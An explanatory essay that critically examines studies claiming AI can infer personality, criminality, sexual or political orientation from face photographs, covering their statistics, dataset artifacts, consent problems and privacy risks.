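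The scores were also consistent, with 79% to 88% of their variation due to differences between people and the rest to differences between photographs of the same person. But the first network is designed to produce the same numbers for different photographs of the same person, so any score calculated from those numbers will be fairly stable, whether or not it is accurate.

The five traits are related differently in the model's scores than on the questionnaires. Agreeable men tended to be slightly more open on the questionnaires (r = 0.20) but less open in the model's scores (r = −0.32). Among women, the correlation between conscientiousness and neuroticism was −0.51 on the questionnaires and −0.77 in the scores. Kachur and colleagues suggest that a general personality factor with a biological basis might explain the stronger correlations, but acknowledge that differences in picture quality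 could too. If sharp, well-lit photographs raise the conscientiousness score, they may also lower the neuroticism score. Either way, the model's five scores overlap more than the questionnaire's do, so someone who reads them as five separate findings about Ilse is counting some of the same evidence twice.

Kachur and colleagues nevertheless present their results as confirming that "human personality is related to individual facial appearance". *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, a critique from 2024, objects that they treat predictive accuracy as evidence for a link between facial structure and character. It also disputes their claim to have got around the unreliability of human raters, since the volunteers who labelled the data were rating themselves. This second objection is less damaging, because self-report is the usual standard in psychology.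 The paper's own limitations support the first objection. Kachur and colleagues acknowledge that makeup, camera angle and slight expressions may have survived the screening, and that the effects of these can't be separated from those of the face itself. The correlations therefore link personality to the photographs people choose to send, which is a weaker finding than a link to their faces.

The work had commercial backing. The paper lists two companies, AIPictor and BestFitMe, among its affiliations and proposes using the technique to match customers with products and people with partners.

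The method's developers later expanded the sample to 128,453 people and retrained the algorithm. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) applied the retrained algorithm to the portraits of 96,000 business graduates. Guenzel and colleagues' 2025 slides report a test on 544 men and 380 women from leading US business schools, none of them in the developers' sample. The correlation between photo scores and survey answers averaged 0.17 for men and 0.19 for women, compared with 0.23 and 0.25 in the 2020 test. That is a drop of roughly a quarter, even though the training sample had ten times as many people.

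That drop may be partly due to differences in the sample and survey. Students at selective business schools probably differ less in personality than the general public, which lowers any correlation, and their survey measured narrower traits that the team had to convert into the Big Five. But the original network may also have learned how Russian-speaking volunteers tend to photograph themselves, which would help little with American portraits. For people outside the original sample, 0.17 to 0.19 seems the safer estimate of the correlation.

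### Votes on famous people

Recruiting volunteers is slow, and they have to answer 75 questions. Chen, Zhu and colleagues avoided both problems with GlanceFace, a model for predicting MBTI types from faces, published in July 2026. They took the types from Personality Database, a website where the public votes on the personalities of well-known people, and the pictures from four face research collections: MS1MV3, CelebA, VGGFace2 and IMDB-Face. The dataset consists of people who appear both on the website and in the collections. The training set has 568,675 pictures of 3,092 people, about 184 each, and the test set covers another 216 people.

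Sang, Mou and colleagues had already collected the site's votes on 28,653 characters for *MBTI Personality Prediction for Fictional Characters Using Movie Scripts* (2022). For example, 300 voters labelled Morpheus from *The Matrix* an ENFJ. They note that the site hides earlier votes while a user is rating, and conclude that voters are free of prior bias. That seems too optimistic, because the totals are available on the site, where researchers collect them, and a user may well have seen them on an earlier visit.

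Voters can also agree because they learned from the same material. Personality Database's wiki has a section called *Typology Starterpack*, which covers how to type yourself and others, common mistypes, "impossible type combinations" and the divided professional opinion on the MBTI. Two users who have read the same guide may give an actor the same type, whether or not it is accurate.

### Turning votes into labels

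Suppose an invented actor, Tomas Reuvik, has 100 votes on the introversion–extraversion axis, 95 of them for introversion. A hard label would record him as an introvert and discard the five votes for extraversion. A soft label keeps the proportion, 0.95, and training pushes the network's output toward that value. For an actor with 55 votes for introversion and 45 for extraversion, the soft label is 0.55, so the correct output is an uncertain one.

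Three teams have treated such votes differently. Theil and colleagues kept the proportions for their chief executives without further weighting. Sang and colleagues used the majority letter, but dropped characters with fewer than three votes and any axis where less than 60% of voters agreed, so the 55:45 actor would have had no label on this axis in their data. The GlanceFace team kept him but reduced his influence on training, based on how many people voted and how closely they agreed.

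Agreement enters through entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a vote in which a share p chose one letter, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, and an even split has an entropy of 1. For the two actors, the calculation gives

- 95:5: H = 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.29
- 55:45: H = 0.55 × 0.862 + 0.45 × 1.152 = 0.99

The simplest way to turn entropy into a weight is to subtract it from 1. Reuvik then gets a weight of 0.71 and the other actor gets 0.007, about a hundredth as much. A ten-point majority provides almost no information by this measure.

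Entropy alone would give full weight to four votes that happen to agree. If 70% of all users think an actor is an introvert, the chance that the first four voters all say so is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The number of votes therefore has to count as well. GlanceFace lets the influence of each factor be adjusted separately. The team found that moderate values worked best, because strongly emphasizing reliable labels made the network learn mostly from a small group of people.

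This kind of weighting can also increase the influence of an error that most voters share. If 95% of voters consider Reuvik an introvert because he always plays lonely detectives, his portrait becomes one of the most heavily weighted examples in the training set.

GlanceFace makes four either-or decisions, one per axis, which combine into one of 16 types. Outputs of 0.8 for introversion, 0.6 for sensing, 0.7 for feeling and 0.55 for judging become ISFJ, but the label doesn't show that the last decision was nearly even.

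The pictures go through a face network like the one in Kachur and colleagues' first step. GlanceFace adds features from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. The developers wanted to give the face network some of the model's general knowledge about what people look like and how others describe them.

### 57 right out of 216

GlanceFace predicts the full type correctly for 57 of the 216 people in the test (26.39%). The best of the other face networks that the team trained for comparison gets 48 right (22%). The difference of nine people is weak evidence that GlanceFace is a better method, because the test is small and the 95% confidence interval for GlanceFace's result, about 21% to 32%, includes the other network's 22%. Both networks were tested on the same people, so a person-by-person comparison would be more precise, but it would still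 be based on a difference of nine people.

The team also tested the parts of its system separately. A plain face network identified 41 people's types correctly. Adding the features from Qwen3-VL raised this to 42, adding the vote weighting instead raised it to 51, and adding both gave the 57. Most of the improvement came from weighting the votes. If Qwen3-VL has learned from captioned pictures who some of these celebrities are, its features could also carry unwanted hints of their reputations.

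Whether 57 is a lot depends on how many people a program could get right without looking at the faces. Its best strategy would be to name the most common type every time. Guessing at random among the 16 types would get 1 in 16 right, or 6.25%, which is 13 or 14 people. GlanceFace did about four times as well as that, but random guessing is a fair baseline only if all types are equally common.

How well this works depends on how unevenly people are split on each of the four axes. If the axes are independent and the more common letter on each covers a share m of the people, the most common type covers a share m⁴.

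| Share with the more common letter on each axis | Share with the most common type | People right out of 216 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 13–14 |
| 60% | 13% | 28 |
| 65% | 18% | 39 |
| 70% | 24% | 52 |

At least 70% of the test group share a letter on sensing–intuition, but the other axes may be more even, so the bottom row probably makes the model look worse than it is. If the four shares were 55%, 70%, 60% and 65%, the most common type would cover 15% of the people, and a program that always guessed that type would get about 32 of them right. GlanceFace would still be ahead, but by a factor of less than two. All its published competitors are face networks, which can learn from the training data which types are common, so beating them doesn't answer the question.

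The right baseline also changes with the group. About 60% of the film characters in Sang and colleagues' training data are labeled sensing, whereas voters labeled most of Theil and colleagues' executives intuitive. A program that always predicts "intuition" would match the labels of most of the executives but only about 40% of the film characters.

The GlanceFace team uses the F1 score to reflect performance across all the types, including the rare ones. The score is 18%, well below the accuracy of 26%, which also suggests that many of the 57 correct answers fall in the common types.

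GlanceFace's accuracy averages 71.4% across the four MBTI axes. If its mistakes on one axis were unrelated to its mistakes on another, it would get all four letters right for 0.714⁴, or 26%, of people, which is almost exactly the published figure. So there is no sign that the model recognises whole types rather than judging each axis separately.

These figures combine the scores from all of a person's pictures. The model's stated purpose is to help a robot adjust to someone it has just met, a task closer to judging a single picture. On single pictures, the average accuracy per axis falls to 66.6%. Accuracy on introversion–extraversion, perhaps the most useful axis for a robot starting a conversation, is 57.4%, slightly below the 57.6% of one of the ordinary networks in the comparison.

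### What the voters already knew

The network receives only the face, but the voters who supplied its labels also knew the celebrities' public image, which changes what the network can learn from those labels.

For a fictional character, the extra knowledge does no harm. Morpheus has no personality outside the films, so people who have watched them know all there is to know about it. Sang and colleagues defend the votes by citing a 1981 study in which friends judged a person's MBTI type accurately. That comparison is reasonable for characters but weaker for actors, because fans don't see an actor's everyday life as friends do.

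Film casting alone could produce a link between faces and personality votes. Suppose casting directors choose Tomas Reuvik to play lonely detectives because he has a narrow face and heavy brows, and choose similar men for similar parts. Viewers see the films and vote "introvert". A network trained on these votes will learn to associate narrow faces and heavy brows with introversion. It will also predict the votes correctly for other actors in the test set, because the same industry cast them. The correlation is real, but it comes from how films are made, so an employer could not use it to judge the personality of a warehouse manager with heavy brows.

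Gender could work in a similar way. Suppose voters assign "feeling" to 65% of famous women and "thinking" to 65% of famous men. A program that could only tell men from women would be right about this axis 65% of the time. GlanceFace is right 69% of the time on single pictures. Thinking–feeling is its best axis by AUC (0.74, compared with 0.60 for introversion–extraversion), and its activation patterns differ more between thinking and feeling than between the two sides of any other axis. This doesn't prove that GlanceFace relies on gender, but a stereotype that women are emotional and men are rational would produce such a result. Scoring men and women separately, as Kachur and colleagues did, would show how much accuracy remains when gender can't help.

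Occupation matters as well. Most of Theil and colleagues' 32 executives come out as extraverted, intuitive, thinking and judging (ENTJ), a type the Myers-Briggs Company calls the "Decisive Strategist". Perhaps such people are more likely to become executives, but voters who know that someone runs a large company may simply be describing the job. A face network could learn the association from a suit collar or the look of a professional portrait, if the crop leaves any of these cues visible.

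Theil and colleagues tried to validate the votes using 2,200 profiles on the site that had votes on both the MBTI and the Big Five. They found that the two sets of votes correlate much as questionnaire scores do. For example, people whom voters see as introverts also get low votes for extraversion. But users of the same site supplied both sets, so if they wrongly believe that an actor is shy, they will call him introverted under one system and low in extraversion under the other. The test shows that voters understand how the two systems relate. Checking whether they are right about the people would require giving the celebrities a questionnaire.

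When GlanceFace assigns Ilse the type ESTJ, the label can mean at most that users of Personality Database would probably vote for ESTJ if she were famous and had the sort of career that usually goes with a face like hers. Ilse is a warehouse manager, and it is hard to see who would need that prediction about her.

The developers write that the predictions reflect perceived impressions, not intrinsic personality, and that nobody should use them for high-stakes decisions. They list demographic bias, loss of privacy and use in profiling or discrimination as risks, and ask for consent, fairness tests and human oversight in any deployment. They also produced heat maps of the parts of the face the network responds to, but warn readers not to take them as evidence of a link between features and character. The warning is well founded, because the network responds to the eyes, nose and mouth for almost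 every trait, and the maps for most pairs of traits are nearly identical, with correlations above 0.90.

### Whether the people pictured agreed

Kachur and colleagues' volunteers consented to researchers using their faces to study personality. They had not agreed to publication, so the team has kept their photographs private. The first network, however, was trained on roughly 2 million openly available photographs from search engines. The people in them had presumably put them online, or let others do so, for reasons other than personality research.

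None of the people in GlanceFace volunteered for a personality test. One of its four picture collections, MS1MV3, is a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft Research published in 2016 with about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people. Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down* reports that the images came from the internet and that nobody sought the consent of the people in them. Harvey (2021), in *Microsoft Celeb*, found that most of these people were American and British actors, but a search for "journalist" turned up 798 people with 69,219 pictures. Others were academics, activists and artists, including several well-known critics of surveillance. GlanceFace includes only people with votes on Personality Database, so its 3,308 subjects are probably more famous on average than the people in MS-Celeb-1M.

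Microsoft took the MS-Celeb-1M collection offline in 2019. It told the press that the site had been for academic purposes and that the employee who ran it had left, and on another occasion said that the research challenge was over. Neither statement included a request that other researchers stop using the pictures, and many continued. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, checked a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cite MS-Celeb-1M or its offshoots, and counted 54 uses in papers from 2020 alone. According to Harvey, Microsoft's own researchers used the collection in a paper in November 2019. Copies also circulated through file-sharing networks, and a competition that year offered 25 gigabytes of the cropped faces for download. VGGFace2, another of GlanceFace's sources, has also been withdrawn.

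The licence had little effect either. It allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited users from passing on the data or anything derived from it. Peng and colleagues found 21 public code repositories with models trained on the collection, 18 of them under licences that permit commercial use. A company can download such a model without obtaining the photographs.

People who don't object to their photographs being used for face recognition may still object to labels that are added later. Peng and colleagues treat adding labels to existing pictures as a separate source of harm. They examined 41 derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M and two other collections, and found that seven had added labels, including gender, race or ethnicity, and attractiveness. Harvey describes one such case, in which researchers sent MS-Celeb-1M pictures to a commercial face-analysis service and used its race scores to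 sort people into four groups. Nobody in the pictures had stated their race, so the labels were inferences, which later researchers used as data.

MBTI types are less sensitive than race scores. The votes were already public, and listing an actor as an ISFJ in a research dataset does him little harm. But he has no practical way to correct the entry, whatever the law may require of the people who made it. The developers' request for consent covers the people the finished model will be used on, but not the 3,308 people whose faces and reputations were used to build and test it. The team has also put its dataset and code online, so other developers can train on the same labels.

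## What the accuracy figures mean for one person, and where the signal comes from

In Kachur and colleagues' study, personality scores from photos correlated with volunteers' questionnaire scores at 0.24 on average. Suppose Ilse Varnholt's employer buys a model of that accuracy and runs her staff portrait through it, and the result places her in the lowest fifth for conscientiousness. If the scores and the trait both follow a bell curve, the correlation alone determines how often such a placement is correct.

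### From a correlation to one person

Pairwise accuracy, the chance that the model correctly ranks two randomly chosen people on a trait, follows from the correlation r. The model ranks a pair correctly when the difference in their scores has the same sign as the difference in the trait. In standard units, the score difference equals r times the trait difference, plus √(1 − r²) times random noise. If the trait difference is plotted on one axis and the noise on the other, pairs of people scatter evenly in every direction around the centre. The wrongly ranked pairs fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). For r = 0.24, that angle is 76°, so the wedges take up 152 of the 360 degrees, and the model ranks 42% of pairs wrongly and 58% correctly. The formula ½ + arcsin(r)/π gives the same result.

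There is no equally simple formula for the lowest fifth, but a computer can work out the shares from the same two bell curves:

| Correlation | Pairs ranked correctly | In the lowest predicted fifth and belong there | In the lowest predicted fifth but above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.13 | 54% | 25% | 43% |
| 0.18 | 56% | 28% | 40% |
| 0.24 | 58% | 30% | 37% |
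| 0.31 | 60% | 34% | 33% |
| 0.50 | 67% | 44% | 22% |

The report about Ilse has a 30% chance of being right. She is more likely (37%) to be more conscientious than average, and she has an 11% chance of being in the highest fifth. With the correlation of 0.18 that the retrained algorithm achieved on American business students, her chance of being above average rises to 40%.

The correlation also determines how much the portrait narrows down the trait. A program that gives everyone the average score has a typical error of one standard deviation, and a model with correlation r reduces that to √(1 − r²) standard deviations, or 0.97 when r = 0.24. If Ilse's photo score is one standard deviation below average, the best estimate of her conscientiousness is only 0.24 standard deviations below, at about the 41st percentile. The range that contains the true value 95% of the time runs from the 2nd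 percentile to the 95th. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023) report similar figures from real data in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation*, with a correlation of 0.22 and a typical error of 0.976.

*Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) recommends that anyone who sorts people into two groups add a third for uncertain cases. Suppose the employer's software labeled someone more or less conscientious than average only when the label was at least 75% likely to be correct. At r = 0.24, it could label about six people in 1,000 and would have to mark the rest "unsure."

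The correlation is still useful to someone who deals with people in bulk. An advertiser who wants to reach the least conscientious fifth of the public, and sends a million messages to people the model places there, reaches about 300,000 of them, compared with 200,000 if it chose recipients at random. The other 700,000 messages cost little. Kosinski and colleagues warn that even moderately accurate predictions can matter a great deal across a large population, but they also write that their own model can't determine any one person's views conclusively.

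### When the trait is rare

Yes-or-no labels also have the problem that, if few people have a trait, even an accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Gelman and colleagues take the example of sexual orientation. They assume that 4% of the population is gay, and that a system recognises 90% of gay people and correctly clears 90% of straight people. In a hypothetical firm with 1,000 employees, 40 would be gay, and the system would flag 36 of them, along with 96 of the 960 straight employees. Only 27% of the 132 people flagged would be gay. Even a system that found every gay employee would have to clear about 96% of the straight ones for most of the people it flagged to be gay.

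People do worse than that. Gelman and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 24 students judged photographs, half of them showing gay people, and got 60% right. If the students were equally good at recognising both groups, a "gay" verdict from one of them about someone in the general population would raise the probability that the person is gay from 4% to about 6%. People also don't allow for how rare a trait is unprompted. Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2018) describes a survey of website users who assumed that 90% of people are heterosexual but guessed "heterosexual" only 60% of the time when shown a photograph.

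These calculations assume a fixed threshold, but a user can move it. Kosinski and Wang give this answer in a note on their much-criticised 2018 study, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*. Their software scored photographs of gay and straight people, and in its best test, with five pictures of each man, it had an AUC of 0.91. They describe a group of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay, compared with seven in a random hundred. Of the top 30, 23 were gay, and of the top ten, nine were.

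So a low base rate doesn't protect everybody, just as it didn't protect every pseudonymous account. A user who is willing to miss most of the targets can get a fairly accurate short list. Kosinski and Wang's comparison of the 91% with the accuracy of mammograms is less helpful. The 91% is how often the software ranks a gay man above a straight one, but a reader could easily mistake it for the chance that a flagged man is gay, which is 47% in their own list of 100.

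### Photographs from different sources

A high test score may have little to do with faces. The clearest cases are the studies in which software supposedly recognised criminals, where the photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different sources.

*The Criminality From Face Illusion* examines a paper by Hashemi and Hall, who reported 97% accuracy in telling criminals from non-criminals. They used 5,000 mugshots from a US standards agency collection for the criminals and 5,000 pictures from five other face collections for the non-criminals. The mugshots were paper prints digitised with one model of camera, whereas the other pictures were taken of live people with many cameras. The mugshots were stored in a file format that keeps every detail, and the others in one that discards some. The mugshots were originally greyscale, while Hashemi and Hall had converted the others from colour.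 A neural network could have scored 97% by learning any of these differences. Hashemi and Hall mentioned some of them but thought they had little effect. They later agreed with the journal to retract the paper.

*The Criminality From Face Illusion* tests this explanation with a much cruder program, which only counts the directions of the edges in each part of a picture. The test used 1,721 mugshots from the same agency and 1,721 ordinary news-style portraits from another collection. After training on 60% of these pictures, the program told the two sets apart in the other 40% with 95.86% accuracy. It then labelled 63% of the 689 portraits from a third collection criminal, though few if any of the people in them are likely to have a conviction. None of the papers that claimed to detect criminality had run such a check.

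The study of Chinese identity photographs, which reported 89.51% accuracy, has a similar flaw. Police forces supplied or published the pictures of the criminals, and the researchers collected the rest from the web. The supposed criminals included 330 people whom the police wanted as suspects.

Better photographs would not help, because "criminal" makes no sense as a property of a face. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* gives the example of five portraits of one man: before he ever thinks of a crime, after he decides to commit one, after he commits it, in prison, and after his release. A developer has to say which of the five show a criminal, and every answer is odd, because it implies either that his face marked him as a criminal from birth or that it changed when he planned the crime, committed it or was convicted. Laws also change and differ between jurisdictions. When the paper appeared,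 about fifteen American states had decriminalised recreational marijuana but federal law still forbade it, so the same face could count as criminal or not depending on which law the software followed. Courts also convict innocent people. The paper's opening illustration shows Thomas Doswell, who spent 19 years in prison for a crime he didn't commit.

The first argument also applies to politics and sexual orientation, but the second does not, because people can report those attributes themselves. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* proposes that journals reject any study in which each label's pictures all come from a source used only for that label. For anyone still unconvinced, it also suggests a fair test using pairs of identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or two people cropped from the same group photograph.

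### Makeup, beards and camera angles

According to Gelman and colleagues, Kosinski and Wang took their 35,326 pictures from a single dating site, where about half the people were looking for a partner of the same sex. Differences between websites therefore can't explain their results. Leuner reports that with one picture per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women, while human judges scored 0.61 and 0.54. All the people were white and American. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, objects that the study left out other groups and allowed only two orientations. Kosinski and Wang accept both limits but argue, reasonably, that neither affects the finding for the people they studied.

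The dispute is about why the software succeeded. Kosinski and Wang found that gay men in their sample had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads on average than straight men, and that lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. They linked these differences to the prenatal hormone theory, the idea that hormones in the womb influence both the shape of the face and later sexual orientation. The outline of the face, which is hard to change by grooming, was enough on its own to give an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women.

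Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a more ordinary explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, which Leuner summarises in detail. Kosinski and Wang had published average faces for each group, and these differed visibly. Of the two women, only the straight one wore eyeshadow. Both gay faces had traces of glasses, and the straight man had more facial hair and darker skin than the gay man. The critics then asked 8,000 Americans 77 questions and found matching differences in what people said about themselves. For example, straight men more often said they worked outdoors, which would darken the skin. Answers to eight yes-or-no questions predicted women's orientation with an AUC of 0.70, practically the same as the software's 0.71 from one photograph. Privacy International highlights this result in *Questions continue about study claiming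 that AI can infer sexual orientation*.

They also offered camera angle as an explanation for the differences in facial outline. A camera held low makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, all features that Kosinski and Wang describe as masculine. If straight men tend to photograph themselves from below and straight women from above, a program that measures faces will find differences in shape that disappear when everyone is photographed from the same angle.

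Leuner retested the earlier result on a new set of 20,910 dating photographs of 10,372 people from many countries. With one picture per person, the AUC was 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women. The result held up in that the software did better than the human judges of the earlier study. But it was more accurate for women, whereas the earlier software had been more accurate for men, and facial outline went from being among the best predictors to among the worst.

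Several of Leuner's further tests bear on the critics' explanation:

- *Beards and glasses.* When Leuner balanced the sample of men so that gay and straight men were equally likely to have facial hair, the AUC hardly changed (0.67). The same happened with glasses. Neither can be the whole explanation, at least for men.
- *Head angle.* Leuner found no strong correlation between orientation and the angle of the head, and concludes that the two are unrelated. That goes too far. The sideways tilt of men's heads correlated at 0.16 with their orientation, which is small but about as large as many of the correlations in this field. Leuner had also discarded all pictures with a marked upward or downward angle beforehand.
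- *Changed appearance.* The three critics had photographed themselves twice, with makeup, glasses, beard and camera angle altered to fit a stereotype. Leuner's models gave both pictures of each person the same label. There were only six pictures, however, and similar lighting and backgrounds within each pair could have kept the labels the same.
- *Blur.* Leuner shrank each picture to a grid of five by five coloured squares, in which no eye, nose or jaw is visible. A model trained on these still reached 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women.

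The blurring test is the most informative of these, because a model given pictures too blurred to show a face did almost as well as one given clear pictures. The first model must have used colour and brightness. Leuner suggests that differences in these could come from makeup, lighting, retouching, different phones, or the way different websites compress pictures.

The last of these may matter more than Leuner allows. All the pictures of straight people came from one dating site. That site had few gay users, so Leuner added one site for gay men and another for gay women. Before filtering, these supplied 90% of the gay men's photographs and 93% of the gay women's. If the final selection had similar proportions, much of what the models learned could be the difference between websites, as in the mugshot studies. The sites may also attract people of different ages or from different countries,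 and Leuner didn't control for ethnicity. Kosinski and Wang list the thesis as a successful replication. It confirms that software can sort such photographs, but it is weak evidence that the difference lies in the faces.

They count *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022) as a second replication. Its title attributes the exposure to how people present themselves, which is closer to the critics' view than to the hormone theory.

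Kosinski and Wang reply that they showed the software only the face, that heat maps confirm it did not use the background, and that the underlying network had been trained to recognise the same person under changing conditions, which should make it insensitive to superficial features. The software also worked on photographs from Facebook. These precautions are sensible, but none of them rules out an effect from eyeshadow, which is on the face. The Facebook users were also not a random sample. Gelman and colleagues note that the gay men among them had "liked" pages such as "I love being gay", so they were probably not hiding their orientation in their pictures.

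Gelman and colleagues see the signals as deliberate. "Gaydar" was originally the ability of gay people to recognise one another when being recognised by others was risky, and it relied on dress, voice, posture and place. On a dating site, people want potential partners to know whom they are looking for. A test on such photographs therefore partly measures how well software detects signals that people chose to send.

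Stereotypes alone can also produce high accuracy. In October 2026 Datta and colleagues had two image generators alter each of 1,002 artificial faces to look "gay" or "straight", without adding flags or other people. Classifiers then told the two sets apart 83% to 88% of the time. As expected, they did no better than guessing when the team randomly split pictures made with the same instruction into two halves. The people pictured don't exist, so they have no orientation to detect. The classifiers had learned the stereotypes in the generators' output. The experiment doesn't show that stereotypes explain the results for real dating photographs, but it does show that a classifier can reach 85% accuracy without any biological difference to detect.

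### A portrait without makeup

If self-presentation explained the whole signal, removing it should make the signal disappear. Kosinski and colleagues came closest to removing it in their study of political orientation, which used portraits of 591 people taken at a private American university in 2018 and 2019. Everyone wore the same black T-shirt, took off their jewellery, shaved off any facial hair, and wiped their face until a fresh wipe showed no trace of cosmetics. A headband held back their hair. They sat upright in front of the same camera, breathed out and relaxed their faces. The portraits of liberals and conservatives therefore came from one source, unlike the photographs compared in the criminality studies.

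Software turned each portrait into a face embedding of 256 numbers. The team took each participant's score on a five-question scale from conservative to liberal and removed the part that age, gender and ethnicity could predict. It then used the embedding to predict what remained of each person's score, with a model fitted to everyone else. The predictions correlated with the remaining scores at 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.30).

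Age, gender and ethnicity, without any photograph, predicted political orientation with a correlation of 0.23. Practically all of that was due to gender, because the women in the sample were more liberal. Adding the face raised the correlation to 0.31. Demographics and the face each explained about 5% of the variation in political orientation, or roughly 10% together, and the square root of 0.10 is about 0.31. About half of the variation the best model explained could therefore be predicted from gender alone.

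The study's result for human raters is much less reliable. The title and summary say that people can do what the software does, with a correlation of 0.21. But a single rating correlated with the participants' own answers at 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. When Kosinski and colleagues averaged several ratings of the same face, the correlation rose to 0.10 with eight raters, peaked at 0.21 with eleven, and fell to 0.02 with thirteen. Only 145 faces had eleven ratings or more. Averaging removes noise, but if one rating correlates at 0.02 and the raters' errors are unrelated, eleven ratings together should reach only about 0.07 (0.02 × √11). Much of the 0.21 is probably due to chance. The raters may also not have been trying very hard. Their answers about whether a person voted for liberals and whether the same person voted for conservatives were almost unrelated (0.05), while the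 participants' own answers to these two questions were near opposites (−0.92).

The software's result looks more reliable, partly because the team also tested it on official portraits of 3,401 politicians from the United States, Britain and Canada. A model trained only on the white participants in the laboratory predicted these politicians' political orientation with a correlation of 0.13. The correlation was above zero in each country, though only 0.08 in Britain. By the table above, 0.13 corresponds to ranking 54 pairs in 100 correctly, so the effect, though real, is nearly useless for judging one politician.

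Eye colour, skin colour, traces of emotion and body mass index did not predict politics among the white participants. The only feature that did was the size of the lower face, which was slightly smaller in liberals. By itself, it predicted politics with a correlation of 0.11.

Kosinski and colleagues describe three ways a stable facial difference could be linked to politics. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until he becomes so. A common cause, such as genes, hormones or family income, may affect both face and politics. Or a way of life may affect the skin and the distribution of fat. They point out that genes account for over half of the variation in both faces and politics, but this doesn't mean that the same genes are involved. Ancestry and social class seem at least as likely to explain the link. Three assistants judged ethnicity from the photographs, classifying each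 participant only as "Caucasian" or not. The result was the same among the white participants alone, so these crude categories don't fully explain it, but white Americans also differ in where their families came from and how they vote.

The sample was young (average age 22) and lopsided (341 Democrats and 49 Republicans). Kosinski and colleagues argue that this would tend to hide a link, and that a larger sample and newer software would find a stronger one. They may be right, and they cite an earlier study of a million profile pictures that found a correlation of 0.38. That study had far more training data, but its pictures also included the smiles, beards and camera angles that the laboratory study removed. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the extra data from the effect of those cues.

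The laboratory study weakens the view that the signal comes entirely from grooming. But the signal that remained after participants wore headbands and used face wipes was small, and the study doesn't show that character is visible in the face.

### A warning or a revival

Kosinski and Wang say they published the study of sexual orientation as a warning and would be delighted to be wrong. Companies and governments already use face recognition, patents describe ways to infer intimate traits from faces, and archives hold portraits of billions of people. They argue that anyone with ordinary skills could have done the same work with public data and existing software, so withholding the study would have left only the potential victims unaware of the risk. As a precedent, they cite Kosinski's 2013 work showing that Facebook "likes" reveal intimate traits. Within weeks, Facebook had stopped making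 likes publicly visible.

They also make a scientific argument. They concede that physiognomists relied on anecdotes and racist theories, but argue that a badly supported claim can still be partly true. The paper on politics argues more carefully that the face and the mind could influence each other in so many ways that it would be extraordinary if they had no connection at all. Critics who rule out every such link in advance are not following the evidence either.

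The opposing argument is strongest on how people use such a link. In *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, Spanton and Guest (2022) examine a different algorithm, which other researchers had trained to rate the trustworthiness of faces and then applied to portraits painted between 1500 and 2000. The ratings rose over the centuries, and the researchers concluded that people had come to trust each other more. They later added a note that the algorithm rates only how trustworthy a face appears. It had been trained on artificial faces that were all white, and on photographs of real faces its ratings correlated with people's impressions at only 0.22. Spanton and Guest object that the researchers treated an impression as a fact about behaviour, which is the old mistake of physiognomy. They argue that even a program meant only to reproduce impressions makes a prejudice systematic,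 and that anyone can then apply it to people whose faces its makers never considered.

Sublime explains why people easily make this mistake with machine learning. A doctor knows that diseases cause symptoms and asks questions accordingly. A network is trained on symptoms and diagnoses together and learns to compute the diagnosis from the symptoms, as if the symptoms caused the disease. For faces, nobody has a well-tested account of the causes, so people can easily mistake the computation for an explanation. Sublime thinks removing biased examples from the training data doesn't help with this, because the fault lies in how people interpret the model. Leuner reports Todorov's worry that talk of such software may encourage repressive governments to try it, even if it doesn't work.

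Much of the dispute comes from treating two claims as one. The evidence is fairly good that photographs allow better-than-chance predictions about private traits, but thin that the face displays a person's inner nature. The privacy warning depends only on the first claim, so Kosinski and Wang could have left out the hormone theory. They write that the threat to privacy would remain even if the differences came entirely from grooming and lifestyle, since people make many of those choices without thinking. They insist in their note that the study was not about the origins of homosexuality, but Gelman and colleagues quote the paper as setting out to "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation".

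Some critics also overstate their case. Stanford CIS quotes an officer of the gay rights organisation GLAAD as saying that technology "cannot identify someone's sexual orientation". That is true if it means technology cannot do so with certainty. But it would be dangerous to reassure a man with this claim in a country that imprisons gay people, because the authorities there may accept a list on which one name in three or four is right. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues avoid this mistake. Privacy International reports that they concluded the privacy worries have less to do with artificial intelligence than with mass surveillance.

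### Exposed or misjudged

Sexual relations between people of the same sex are a crime in 66 countries and punishable by death in six UN member states, according to Datta and colleagues. Suppose the police in such a country score the identity photographs of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay, and bring in the 100 with the highest scores. The table shows how many of those 100 would be gay at different levels of accuracy. The row for 0.91 uses Kosinski and Wang's count. The 0.81 and 0.68 levels are the results for men from one picture in the original study and in Leuner's. The counts in those two rows are rough calculations that assume the scores follow a bell curve.

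| AUC | Gay men exposed | Straight men wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 70 | 30 |
| 0.91 | 47 | 53 |
| 0.81 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.68 | 17 | 83 |
| 0.5 (guessing) | 7 | 93 |

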